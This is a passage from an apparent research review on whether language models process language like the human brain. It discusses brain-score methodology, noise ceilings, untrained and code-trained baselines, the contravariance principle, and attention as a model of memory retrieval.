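Several of the 2021 findings also disappeared under the stricter test. Transformers that read from left to right no longer fitted brain activity consistently better than recurrent networks or transformers that read in both directions. How well a model predicted the next word correlated with its brain score only when the comparison included static word vectors, which do badly on both measures. Among models that use context, the correlation was not significant in any of the three datasets when the researchers used each model's best method of extracting activations.

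A sentence has several tokens but gives only one fMRI response, so researchers have to combine the tokens' activations or pick one. When Hadidi and colleagues used only the last token, left-to-right transformers significantly outperformed two-way ones in 51.1% of comparisons on the passages, but this fell to fewer than 10% when they averaged or summed the tokens. Researchers who try only one method could easily mistake its effect for a difference between models.

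However, in the single-sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes grows as a sentence unfolds, which may reflect the reader building up its meaning. Position may therefore be more than a confound. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a brain response to position from a response to linguistic content that changes with position. Their analysis shows that these recordings are not enough to establish that GPT-2 XL captures much beyond the simple features, but the model may still do so.

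The critique also has a limited scope. In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, a co-author of Goldstein's study, agrees that shuffled data undermine certain results but traces them to one thread of papers. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found shuffled data in only one. The objection also doesn't apply to Tuckute and colleagues' main result, because they tested their predictions on new people and new, unconnected sentences. Schrimpf has since worked with AlKhamissi and Tuckute on a stricter test that holds out whole topics, which cut trained models' raw scores in half.

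### Prediction or useful features?

Even where the correlation between next-word prediction and brain fit holds up, it may not mean that the brain predicts words. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) used brain scans of five people listening to about five hours of podcasts, with a separate story held out for testing. It compared 97 sets of activations from models that predict words, translate, label parts of speech and do other language tasks. The better a set of activations was for predicting the next word, the better it fitted the brain (r = 0.847), which agreed with the earlier claims.

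Antonello and Huth then measured how well each set of activations helped reconstruct the other 96, to estimate how much generally useful linguistic information it contained. This correlated with brain fit just as strongly (r = 0.864). Usefulness for reconstructing the activations of a model that translates English into German also correlated with brain fit (r = 0.780). By the reasoning behind the predictive account, this would suggest that English speakers understand podcasts by translating them into German, although none of the participants spoke German fluently. They instead propose that predicting words is one of many ways to discover features of language, such as topic and part of speech, and that models fit the brain because the brain's responses also depend on these features.

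Comparing the layers of GPT-2 supports this account. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, so if the brain represented these predictions, that layer should explain some brain activity that the other layers cannot. In the smallest GPT-2, the ninth of twelve layers fitted brain activity best, and the last layer explained no significant additional variance. Antonello and Huth do not consider this evidence against predictive coding, because the brain may predict at a more abstract level than words, or on a scale that fMRI cannot detect. They conclude only that brain fits do not currently support the theory.

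Goldstein and colleagues' evidence of activity before a word begins is harder to explain this way, but it faces a related objection. Words in ordinary speech depend on each other. For example, *pepper* often follows "salt and", so a vector for *pepper* also carries information about *salt*. A map from that vector could predict the brain's response to *salt*, before *pepper* begins, even if the listener predicted nothing. Goldstein and colleagues removed the information shared with the previous word's vector and still found the effect. But Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, describes a new study by Ina Schönmann and colleagues, who conclude that dependencies within speech can explain the apparent prediction.

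The same objection applies to *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023). They found that adding information about later words to a model improved its fit to fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to short stories, and argued from this that the brain predicts over several timescales. Antonello and Huth reply that such information can improve the fit even if the brain computes it for some other purpose.

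### How high is the noise ceiling?

Schrimpf and colleagues' figure of nearly 100% depends on the noise ceiling as well as the model. If every recording is the same underlying signal plus independent noise, and researchers average n recordings of the same sentences, the highest correlation a model can reach is:

ceiling = √(S / (S + N/n))

where S is the variance of the signal and N is the variance of the noise. If the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, the ceiling is 0.32 for one recording and 0.71 for the average of nine. Researchers never observe the signal by itself, so they have to estimate the ceiling from how consistent the recordings are. Schrimpf and colleagues predicted each person's responses from those of other people and extrapolated to an infinitely large group.

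*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, including Schrimpf, 2026) compares common methods of estimating the noise ceiling and finds that they underestimate the true ceiling in different settings. One reason is that people's brains differ in anatomy and organisation. A person may respond to a sentence consistently, but differently from other people, and a method that assumes a common signal then counts part of that response as noise.

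If the estimated ceiling is too low, a model looks better than it is. A model with a raw correlation of 0.30 scores 94% against an estimated ceiling of 0.32, but would score 75% if the true ceiling were 0.40. So a score near 100% could mean that the model captures everything that can be explained, or that the researchers underestimated the ceiling. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a larger collection of recordings, held out whole topics or stories for testing, and found that current models still fall short of the estimated ceilings.

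### A test that no model passed

The harshest verdict so far comes from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*. Jia argues that a good prediction score is not enough to claim that a model resembles the brain, and proposes a set of tests called L-PACT. A comparison between a model and the brain has to pass four "gates":

- The model's activations must predict held-out brain activity better than simple baselines and better than tough controls, such as random numbers or the model's own activations shifted in time.
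- The pattern of similarity between the model and different parts of the brain must resemble the pattern between one brain recording and another.
- Removing a candidate mechanism from the model's activations must selectively harm the prediction of the matching brain activity.
- The fit must come close to the consistency between brain recordings.

The result must also hold up across participants and recording sessions, and a strong result on one test cannot make up for failing another. Jia applied the tests to three sets of recordings from a total of 30 people. None of the 146 final decisions was positive, and no model passed even one test in any of them. Looser standards would have produced many successes. Without the tougher controls, models beat the simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons.

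This is good evidence that a single favourable score can mislead, but it does not show that models are unlike brains. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation between predictions and recordings. Other researchers have found clear positive fits in much larger groups, so the weak fits here may be partly due to Jia's data or processing. One dataset supplied 378 of the comparisons, and it had only one usable session for the second gate.

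The tests might also be too strict. To check that they could detect a real resemblance, Jia used recordings from one session in place of a model and compared them with recordings from another. These passed the second and fourth gates in one dataset but not in another, and Jia did not test them on the first and third. Only a simulation with an artificial signal passed all four. Until recordings from one brain pass every gate when compared with recordings from another, a model's failure is hard to interpret.

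### What survives the controls

When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, sentences or stories, GPT-2 XL still predicted activity in all three datasets, and models that use context still outperformed static word vectors. Some of that advantage may come from information about word position, which static vectors lack. The evidence from other recordings is stronger. Caucheteux and colleagues found a linear relation between model activations and brain responses in their 304 listeners, and Hadidi and colleagues report that in studies with long, natural stories, models that predict the next word better often fit brain activity better.

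AlKhamissi and colleagues followed eight Pythia transformers through training and found that this relation faded once the models surpassed human language proficiency, much as the fit to reading times declines when models predict too well. The brain fit rose mainly while the models were learning grammar, and levelled off while their world knowledge and reasoning continued to improve. This suggests that the activations that match the language network mostly concern linguistic form. People with damage confined to that network can lose language but keep their ability to reason, which is consistent with this interpretation.

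*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) goes beyond correlation by training language models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict words in the same texts. These models did worse on language tests, especially of meaning and grammar, and the paper concludes that language models need to match the brain to be good at language. But if brain responses depend on meaning and grammar, training a model's activations not to predict those responses will tend to remove information about meaning and grammar. The experiment is strong evidence that brains and models represent some of the same information, but it doesn't show that they obtain or use it in the same way.

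The distinction matters because a network with a quite different mechanism would also need this information to predict text well. A match with the brain is therefore likely whether or not the mechanism is shared, so it raises confidence in a shared mechanism only slightly. To learn more, researchers would have to find out which information produces the match, as *Back to the Feature* recommends, because a single score combines all of it. They would also need sentences on which capable models disagree, since brain responses to these could count against some of the models. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested in 2021 recording responses to the sentences for which models' predictions differ most.

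## Does a transformer have to learn human language to match the brain?

A brain score depends on a flexible network and on a linear map that researchers fit to brain recordings. If these are enough for a good score, networks that never learned a human language should score about as well as networks that did. Researchers have tested this with untrained networks, whose weights are random, and with networks trained on proteins, DNA, computer code or nested brackets.

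An untrained network serves as a baseline, like the placebo in a drug trial. Patients who take a placebo often get better, so doctors credit the drug only with the improvement beyond that. If an untrained network's predictions correlate with brain activity at 0.06 and a trained network's at 0.12, learning accounts for only the difference. Testing networks trained on other data then shows whether that difference comes from learning language or from training of any kind.

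A network that never learned a language can't process it as people do, so if such networks match the brain well, a match is poor evidence of a human-like mechanism. If only language-trained networks match, the match must depend on something they learned from language, but they could still use what they learned quite differently from people.

### Networks with random weights

Schrimpf and colleagues ran this control in 2021 by scoring their 43 models again with random weights. Untrained GPT-2 XL reached about 51% of the noise ceiling across their three datasets, and training improved the models' scores by 53% on average. Models that scored well before training also tended to score well after it (r = 0.74). The researchers compared the architecture to the brain structure a child inherits, and training to what the child then learns. But the results also fit the flexibility argument, since a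 network with no knowledge of any language got about half the available score.

A random network can do this because it still converts text into numbers in a consistent way. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) used fMRI recordings of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince* and held out whole ten-minute runs for testing. Every untrained network beat chance, but a list of random vectors, one for each word, did as well as the best of them, a recurrent network, with an average correlation of about 0.063. Untrained GPT-2 did worst. Pasquiou and colleagues suggest that random networks mostly capture the fact that the brain responds similarly each time the same word occurs. GPT-2 mixes each word with its context, so it gives the same word a different vector each time, which may explain its lower score.

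Random networks also carry information about sentence length. Feghhi and colleagues traced this to an operation in GPT-2 XL's first layer that turns numbers averaging zero into numbers with a positive average. When researchers add up the activations of a sentence's tokens, the total therefore tends to grow with the number of tokens. If each token added 0.1, an 8-token sentence would total 0.8 and a 16-token sentence 1.6, so a linear map could easily recover the length.

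In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) added the parts of an untrained transformer layer one at a time to see which ones help it match the brain. The vector of a sentence's last token alone scored close to zero. Mixing the tokens, through either attention or a simple average, raised the score considerably. A tokenizer that splits rare words into several pieces also helped, because the number of pieces reflects how common a word is. The best untrained network averaged 0.32 over five datasets, compared with 0.25 for the best of six trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models.

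AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system may be simpler than researchers had thought, a generic encoder that supplies other systems with useful features. Another possibility is that some of these datasets are too easy. On the single-sentence ECoG recordings, untrained networks scored highly even when they received random tokens instead of the sentence the person had read. The researchers had also used three of the five datasets to choose the network's design. On the other two datasets, the untrained network had mixed results. It beat the trained models on a chapter of *Harry Potter* (0.21 against at most 0.11) but did worse than all of them on 1,000 unrelated sentences (0.19 against 0.29 to 0.37).

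The two groups disagree about how much of this is trivial. An earlier analysis had attributed untrained GPT-2 XL's fit on the passages to sentence length and position. AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated that analysis with their own models and found that these two features predicted only a small part of what the models predicted.

### A child's share of text

Critics often object that language models need far more text than any person encounters. By some estimates, children hear up to about 100 million words in their first ten years. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) tested whether the amount of training text matters for brain fit. They trained GPT-2 networks on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and measured how well each predicted brain responses to the fMRI passages.

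Brain fit rose with the amount of training text. The network trained on 100 million words did not differ significantly from a fully trained GPT-2 (p = .99), while those trained on 1 million and 10 million words did worse. A child-sized amount of text is therefore enough for near-maximal fit on this dataset. However, the network went through the text more than ten times, processing 1.9 billion tokens in all, whereas children do not hear all their language input ten times. The researchers also followed Schrimpf's 2021 scoring procedure, so similarities between neighbouring sentences may have inflated the scores.

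The experiment also showed that an untrained network's score depends on how its random weights are chosen. With the random weights that Hugging Face, a popular software library, supplies for GPT-2, the untrained network scored well above chance. When the researchers instead drew all the weights from a single bell curve, it scored about zero. Learning could therefore seem to explain all of a trained network's score or only part of it, depending on the baseline. The fairest baseline is probably the network with the weights it had when training began, because it differs from the trained network only in its training.

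### Proteins, DNA, code and brackets

Three more recent experiments compared networks trained on human language with networks trained on something else. Iñigo Parra's *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) used pretrained models, including three trained on protein sequences. *Brain Score Tracks Shared Properties of Languages* (Qu, Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) and *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) trained networks from scratch.

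| | Parra, 2025 | Qu and colleagues, 2026 | Parra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Finished models of various designs | GPT-2 networks, five for each kind of data | 25 GPT-2-small networks, five for each kind of data |
| Human language | Various text collections | Wikipedia in seven languages | Simple English stories |
| Other data | Proteins | Human genome, Python code, nested brackets, scrambled English | Python, C, assembly and machine code |
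| Untrained baseline | None | Five networks | Three networks |
| Brain data | fMRI, 243 sentences from passages | fMRI, 243 and 384 sentences from passages | Four datasets, fMRI and ECoG |
| Scale | Relative to noise ceiling | Relative to noise ceiling | Raw correlation |
| Main result | Protein models at most 0.03, weakest text model 0.23 | All seven languages score alike; Python sometimes comes close | On 243 sentences: English 0.122, code 0.069, untrained 0.064 |

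Qu and colleagues reasoned that if networks processed language as people do, a network trained on Indonesian should fit the brains of English readers less well than one trained on English. After training, they gave every network some English vocabulary by adjusting only its embeddings, the table that converts each token into a vector. Brain scores then did not differ significantly between networks trained on the seven languages.

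That result is less damaging than it looks, because readers of different languages may have similar brain responses to the same content. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain–LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, note that the language network has much the same layout in speakers of 45 languages. *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain* (2025) reports that maps from language models to brain activity, fitted on some languages, also predicted brain responses in speakers of nine others. The shared responses seemed to reflect meaning, because word length and frequency could not explain them. Qu and colleagues suggest recording speakers of many languages to measure how similar their responses are.

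Shared meaning can't explain the scores of the networks trained on brackets, the genome and Python, since a genome describes nothing that an English reader would recognise. On the 243 sentences, these networks beat untrained ones by 0.135, 0.226 and 0.343 respectively, where 1 is the noise ceiling. The Python network's score did not differ significantly from that of any network trained on a human language. On the 384 sentences, the three networks scored barely higher than untrained ones. Most of the networks trained on human languages did not improve significantly there either, because untrained networks already scored so highly that there was little room to detect what a network had learned.

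Parra's 2026 experiment tested whether a network could learn from code the kind of abstract structure that helps it match the brain. If so, Python should work best, followed by C, assembly and machine code, because each is further from human language than the one before. The C, assembly and machine code collections contained the same 2.8 million functions. The table gives the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, averaged over all twelve layers.

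| Brain data | Untrained | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, 243 sentences, fMRI | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 unrelated sentences, fMRI | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Stories, fMRI | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Single sentences, ECoG | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

English-trained networks scored clearly higher than code-trained ones on the passages and the unrelated sentences (p < .001 for both), but not on the other two datasets. Code-trained networks scored close to untrained ones on all four datasets, and the scores for the four kinds of code never fell in the predicted order.

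Parra also compared networks and brains without fitting a linear map, by checking whether sentences that produced similar activations in a network also produced similar brain responses. On the 243 sentences, this correlation peaked at 0.14 for English-trained networks and at about 0.07 for code-trained and untrained ones. The flexibility of the linear map therefore can't be the only source of the English-trained networks' advantage on that dataset. On the 384 sentences and the ECoG recordings, however, the networks trained on machine code had the highest correlations.

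### Why the experiments disagree

The protein result is the weakest of the three, though it looks like the clearest evidence that a transformer must learn human language to match the brain. Protein models read sequences of amino acids, each written as a letter, and have no tokens for English words. Their score of 0.03 is far below what untrained networks with an English tokenizer usually reach. The protein models may therefore have failed because they could not represent the sentences properly, regardless of what they had learned. The experiment had no untrained baseline to rule this out.

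Vocabulary also helps to explain why Qu and colleagues' genome and bracket networks did so well, because adjusting their embeddings to English taught them some English. On the 384 sentences, this adjustment multiplied the genome networks' scores by more than eight and the bracket networks' by more than seven. Parra made the same kind of adjustment to one network for each type of code. It raised the average score by 0.028, about half the gap between English and code, while the same amount of extra training on code raised it by only 0.002.

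This explains less of the Python result, because Python networks had respectable scores before the adjustment, which added only 20% to 27%. English in the code does not seem to be the reason either. Qu and colleagues masked comments and text strings in their Python files, while Parra left the strings in, and Parra's Python networks still did worse. How each study summarised layers may matter more. Qu and colleagues reported each network's best layer, which favours a network with one good layer among several poor ones, while Parra averaged all twelve. The training also differed. About 64% of Parra's Python files were exact duplicates, and the networks went through the Python collection almost seven times but through only a third of the assembly code.

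The choice of brain data explains the two null results in Parra's 2026 experiment. On the ECoG recordings and the stories, even a fully trained GPT-2 XL barely improves on simple features, so comparing English and code on these data is unlikely to show much.

### Replacing every content word

Parra then investigated what the English-trained networks had learned that helped them match the brain. They may simply have known the words in the test sentences. To test this, Parra replaced every content word in the training stories, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, with its own invented word, so that *dog* might become *dax* in every story. Parra then trained new networks on these stories, which kept their grammar, word frequencies and patterns of which words occur together.

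In a related test, Parra shuffled the words within each sentence, replaced each content word with a random one of the same part of speech, or did both. The example sentences below are made up. The scores are for the 243 sentences, averaged over three layers and three networks, so they are not exactly comparable with those in the previous table.

| Training text | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | The little dog found a red ball | 0.107 |
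| Invented content words | The plim dax norped a wib tove | 0.115 |
| Shuffled word order | ball a found dog The red little | 0.103 |
| Random content words | The happy tree lost a cold boat | 0.100 |
| Random content words and shuffled order | boat lost a The cold tree happy | 0.096 |

The networks trained on invented words scored as well as those trained on ordinary stories (p = .12), so familiarity with the content words can't explain the advantage of English-trained networks. Most ordinary nouns never appeared in the invented-word training text, so their vectors probably stayed close to their random starting values. A network can still tell such words apart, which may be all that the brain score requires.

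This seems to conflict with *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024), which found that the meanings of a sentence's words mattered more for brain fit than its grammar. But that study altered the test sentences and gave them to a model already trained on English, whereas Parra altered the training text. Brain fit may depend a great deal on which words the network receives during the test, and much less on whether it has learned what they mean.

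The last row of the table is harder to explain for anyone who thinks the networks process language as people do. Text with random content words in random order teaches a network almost nothing about how English words combine, yet training on it lowered the score by only 0.011, about a fifth of the gap between English and code in the main experiment. Function words, word frequencies and the mixture of word types in a sentence may therefore account for much of the gain from English. Parra had three networks in each group and could have missed a moderate effect. Parra also points out that failing to find a difference does not show that two scores are equal.

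### How far the flexibility argument holds for brain scores

A transformer can get a substantial raw brain score without learning human language. In Parra's 2026 experiment, untrained networks reached about half of the English-trained networks' correlation on the passages and 84% of it on the unrelated sentences, and they slightly exceeded it on the ECoG recordings. A raw brain score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about language, let alone that it processes language as people do.

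Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, reached a similar conclusion by scrambling the brain data instead of the training text. Rahbar trained language models to arrange 627 sentences the way brain responses arrange them, which raised a similarity score from 0.10 to 0.34. When Rahbar paired the sentences with the wrong brain responses, the score still reached 0.31. Two unrelated sets of responses score about k/n, where k is the number of dimensions the researcher keeps and n is the number of sentences. Researchers can therefore calculate the chance score before training. With 128 dimensions, it is 128/627, or about 0.20. Correct pairing made a small but reliable difference of 0.03 to 0.07.

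The gains over matched baselines are evidence against the strongest version of the argument, which attributes the whole fit to the architecture and the linear map and so predicts no gain from learning English. On two of Parra's four datasets, English-trained networks beat code-trained ones in almost every layer. They also beat every untrained network on those datasets by about 0.05, but with only three untrained networks, this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

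The more modest version of Luo, Ramscar and Love's argument still holds, because it predicts such gains. A general learner acquires information about English from English text but not from machine code. A gain from training on English therefore shows that the brain's responses depend on something in English text, however the network extracts it.

Pasquiou and colleagues' results offer some evidence that the steps a network uses to process text matter little. They trained a recurrent network, GPT-2 and BERT, and for each one found the 10% of voxels where training improved predictions most. The three sets overlapped by 75%, though the networks process text in very different ways. These voxels overlapped by only 18% with the ones that untrained networks predicted best, so training did more than strengthen the effects of repeated words. Since training improved predictions in similar places for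 all three networks, we can't tell from the improvement which of them, if any, the brain resembles.

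## Do different learners that master language end up working the same way?

The similarity that Pasquiou and colleagues found between three very different networks also fits the idea that language is so hard that any system that masters it has to work in much the same way. If that were true, an LLM's fluency would be good evidence of human-like mechanisms. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins developed this idea with vision in mind and called it the contravariance principle. Futrell and Mahowald apply it to language, and it is the main positive argument against the flexibility view.

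### Why hard tasks might have few solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, count task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand kinds of object can presumably tell a circle from a square on a grey background. Many networks that can tell the shapes apart can't sort the photographs, so fewer systems can do the harder task. Applied to language, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

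1. The harder a task is, the fewer kinds of system can do it.
2. If few kinds of system can do a task, any two that do it probably resemble each other in the ways that matter for doing it.
3. Using language is a very hard task, and both people and LLMs do it.
4. So people and LLMs probably resemble each other in the ways that matter for using language.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of "harder", and Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology. Premise 2 isn't true by definition, because a small set can have very different members. Cao and Yamins offer it as a heuristic, supported by cases such as swimming fins, which evolved separately in several lineages. They warn that it fails when a task is too easy, or when an animal has a trait only because of its ancestry.

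Cao and Yamins's best case is vision. Engineers trained convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small filters, to name the objects in photographs, without using any brain data. Yet the layers predicted the responses of neurons at successive stages of the primate visual system as well as or better than models that researchers had fitted directly to neural recordings. Cao and Yamins argue that this would be a wild coincidence if the networks and the brain did not face similar constraints. Suzuki and Sugawara distinguish models that only describe and predict a phenomenon from models that identify what produces it. Cao and Yamins require a model of the second kind to have parts that correspond to parts of the real system, at least at some level of abstraction, and they give the vision network as an example.

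The evidence for language is weaker. The layer of a language model that fits best can change with the scoring method, and simple features such as sentence length explain much of the fit on the best-known recordings.

### How the principle can be true of a flexible learner

The contravariance principle is compatible with the flexibility argument. The flexibility argument is about how many kinds of data one architecture can learn, while the contravariance principle is about how many mechanisms can handle one kind of data. A transformer might be able to learn many kinds of data and still have only one good way to handle English.

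The backward-text experiment therefore doesn't refute the principle, since the backward models may have found the only workable way to predict backward text. The third step in Luo, Ramscar and Love's argument is that a transformer will succeed with language whether or not it works as people do. That is true only if there is more than one workable way to predict English, which their experiment doesn't test but other evidence supports. Transformers and the newer recurrent networks predict text about equally well, although only transformers keep every earlier word available, and GPT-2 and Pythia compute similar probabilities in different ways across their layers.

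### A mathematical version

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of the principle for networks built from simple units. One common kind of unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive, so a graph of its output is flat and then bends upward. Suppose a task requires an output that stays at zero until x reaches 3 and then rises in step with x. Every one-layer network of these units that does this task needs a unit that bends at 3. A larger network could also contain two units that bend at 5 and cancel each other out, so it would give the same output with different internal parts.

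Yamins and Nayebi call a network minimal if, roughly, it has no redundant units. They prove that if a linear map relates the final layers of two minimal networks, then, apart from rare exceptions, the units in their earlier layers also match after reordering and rescaling. A related theorem covers networks with spare units. If a layer has 1,000 units, the task requires 600 of them, and the two networks match linearly at that layer and the next, then at least 60% of the units match one to one. They conclude that for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, convergence between networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable".

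One of the theorem's conditions is that the networks are close to minimal, and nobody knows whether LLMs or brains are. Yamins and Nayebi point out that larger LLMs keep getting better at prediction, which suggests that the additional units are useful, but they leave the question to future experiments. The theorem also assumes that the two networks' final outputs already match closely, and its guarantee weakens as the mismatch grows. LLMs and readers do not match closely, because LLMs predict names and facts that most readers can't. The theorem therefore better supports convergence between two LLMs than between an LLM and a person.

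Even between LLMs, Yamins and Nayebi call the evidence for convergence "messier" than in vision. Across several dozen models, layers at the same relative depth tend to arrange texts in similar ways, but the architecture, the training objective and later fine-tuning all make a difference. The clearest support for convergence comes from small recurrent networks. Ann Huang and colleagues found that on harder tasks, networks with different random starting weights developed more similar internal dynamics, although their weights differed more.

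### Do networks share a picture of the world?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a related proposal, the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) summarises it as the claim that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The claim is about the similarities between items, not the vectors that represent them. A network trained on photographs and one trained on text might use quite different vectors, yet both place cats closer to dogs than to trucks. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish this from contravariance, which concerns two solutions to the same task. The Platonic hypothesis concerns solutions to different tasks that arise in the same world, and it predicts a weaker resemblance.

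In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (2024), Chen and Bonner examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions in vision networks with varied designs and training objectives. They found that the networks shared a set of dimensions for representing natural images, and that these also matched the brain best. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues make the same case for language as well as vision in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024). They developed a way to choose sentences and images by how much models agree on them, and conclude that high-performing networks match brains because both have converged on the same representations. Not all neuroscientists agree, and a session at the 2025 Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN) debated whether features that networks do not share might also match the brain.

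Even if the representations are shared, the steps that produce them may differ. Two maps of a city will agree on which streets are close together because they show the same city, even if one surveyor walked the streets and the other used aerial photographs. Likewise, two systems that learn from English will both have to register that *dog* and *cat* appear in similar contexts. This is consistent with the flexibility argument, since a general learner would pick up the structure of whatever it learned from.

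### Aliens, sharks and dolphins

Resnik objects to expecting different systems to converge on the same steps. He imagines two aliens, Abbot and Costello, who evolved in another galaxy. Within a year they read nearly everything people have ever written, and they become superb conversationalists. They let scientists examine their brains. Resnik sees no reason to expect those brains to work like ours.

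He also gives real examples of different solutions to the same problem. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins find it by listening for echoes. A program can compute the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it, by iteration or by recursion. Both methods give 55 as the tenth number after 0. An iterative program starts from 0 and 1 and keeps adding the last two numbers, so it needs 9 additions. A simple recursive program splits the problem into two smaller Fibonacci problems, splits those in turn, and solves many of them repeatedly, so it needs 88 additions.

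A defender of contravariance could answer that the Fibonacci task is easy, so we should expect it to have several solutions. If the programs also had to find the fiftieth number quickly, the simple recursive one would fail. Limits on speed and memory therefore help narrow the possible solutions. This is a problem for the comparison with LLMs, because people have to understand speech as it arrives and with limited memory, and LLMs don't.

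The sharks and dolphins are a better counterexample because catching fish is a hard task. They contradict premise 2, since they both catch fish but use quite different senses from each other. They are still compatible with premise 1, because there may be few kinds of animal that can catch fish.

Resnik also objects that language, unlike object recognition, breaks down into very distinct subproblems, such as identifying sounds, working out grammar and guessing what a speaker intends. Separate subproblems allow more combinations of solutions. If there were four, each with three workable solutions, a system could combine them in 81 ways. Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have overemphasised the division, and cite evidence that people process the parts of language together. If grammar and meaning constrain each other, many of the 81 combinations would fail. The reply weakens the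 objection, but evidence that people process language in a unified way does not show that every successful system must do so.

Futrell and Mahowald also answer the examples. They argue that if sharks with easily examined brains arrived in a laboratory run by dolphins, the dolphins would learn a great deal about what catching prey requires and which parts of their own method are optional. This is a good reason to study LLMs, but it defends a different claim from the one Resnik attacked, since the dolphins would learn these things even though sharks work differently.

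### Is it the same task?

Premise 3 requires people and LLMs to be doing the same task. Two commentators on Futrell and Mahowald's article, who are otherwise sympathetic to the contravariance principle, doubt that they are, because LLMs learn from far more text. An LLM may learn from 30 trillion words and a person from roughly 100 million, which is 300,000 times fewer. With that much text, a learner can often rely on memory where a child has to generalise. The commentators add that language models trained on human-sized amounts of text still fall short of people.

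This is a problem for the argument from convergence, because the only models that have mastered language learned it under conditions very unlike ours, even though others were trained under more similar conditions. Cao and Yamins say that systems with different tasks and resources should arrive at different solutions, so their own account leads us to expect differences between these models and people.

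Nair and Phillips also argue that an LLM's response to a predictable word comes entirely from its probabilities, while people's responses may have other causes too. Psycholinguists have learned about those causes from experiments on, for example, linguistic illusions, the consequences of wrong predictions, and how long readers take to use who did what to whom when predicting a verb. A single probability per word doesn't describe how any of these unfold. Nair and Phillips recommend building predictability into models of the steps in human language processing, and add that simpler models have so far been more useful than LLMs for understanding such effects.

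Researchers can also examine the steps an LLM takes to compute its output probabilities. Three kinds of study compare these steps with human processing.

### Attention and human memory

When readers reach *was complaining* in "The resident who lived near the warehouse was complaining", they must retrieve the subject, *resident*, from memory. According to cue-based retrieval theory, the verb supplies cues, such as "subject of a clause", and memory returns the item that matches them best. Retrieval is harder when several items match. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) describes an experiment by Julie Van Dyke in which people read the verb more slowly when *warehouse* was also a subject, as in "The resident who said the warehouse was dangerous was complaining".

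Attention in a transformer works in a similar way. The query vector resembles the set of cues, the key vectors resemble the features of the items in memory, and in both cases the strength of the match determines what the system retrieves. Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis pointed out this parallel in 2021. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023), the paper on Timkey and Linzen's network with a single attention operation, also describes it.

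Ryu and Lewis turned the parallel into a measurement called attention entropy:

entropy = −Σ αⱼ log₂ αⱼ

where αⱼ is the share of attention on earlier word j. If the verb gives 90% of its attention to *resident* and 10% to *warehouse*, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it divides its attention equally, the entropy is 1 bit. More evenly spread attention stands for more competition between words. In a talk, Ryu and Lewis (2022), in *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, reported that entropy rises where the theory predicts interference and that it helps to predict reading times even after accounting for surprisal. They described transformers as "predictive cue-based retrieval parsers". Their 2025 article develops this into a theory of sentence processing, and Futrell and Mahowald cite it as a sign that transformers are closer to models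 of human working memory than anyone had expected.

This resemblance is more specific than a correlation between surprisal and reading time, because it links a particular part of the network to a particular process in people. But the parallel is loose. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention operations, so it would perform 144 retrievals at every word if each operation counted as one. Ryu and Lewis analysed a small subset whose attention followed the grammatical relations they were studying. Choosing operations that behave as the theory requires makes a match more likely, whether or not the rest of the network works as people do.

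Psychologists also disagree about why competing words slow readers down. In one of the two main accounts, competition weakens each item's activation, which delays retrieval. In the other, retrieval always takes about the same time but sometimes returns the wrong item, and the reader has to try again. *Models of retrieval in sentence comprehension* (2016) notes that both predict the slowdown, so a network whose entropy also predicts it could resemble either account or neither. A network can also fit reading data well without attention, as the recurrent networks that Michaelov and colleagues tested did.

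### Early and late layers

A transformer sends every token through its layers in a fixed order, so researchers can treat the layers as a rough stand-in for time. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) converted each layer's activations into predictions. Predictions from early layers better matched fast human measures, such as how long the eyes rest on a word, while those from later layers better matched slower measures, such as the N400 brain response.

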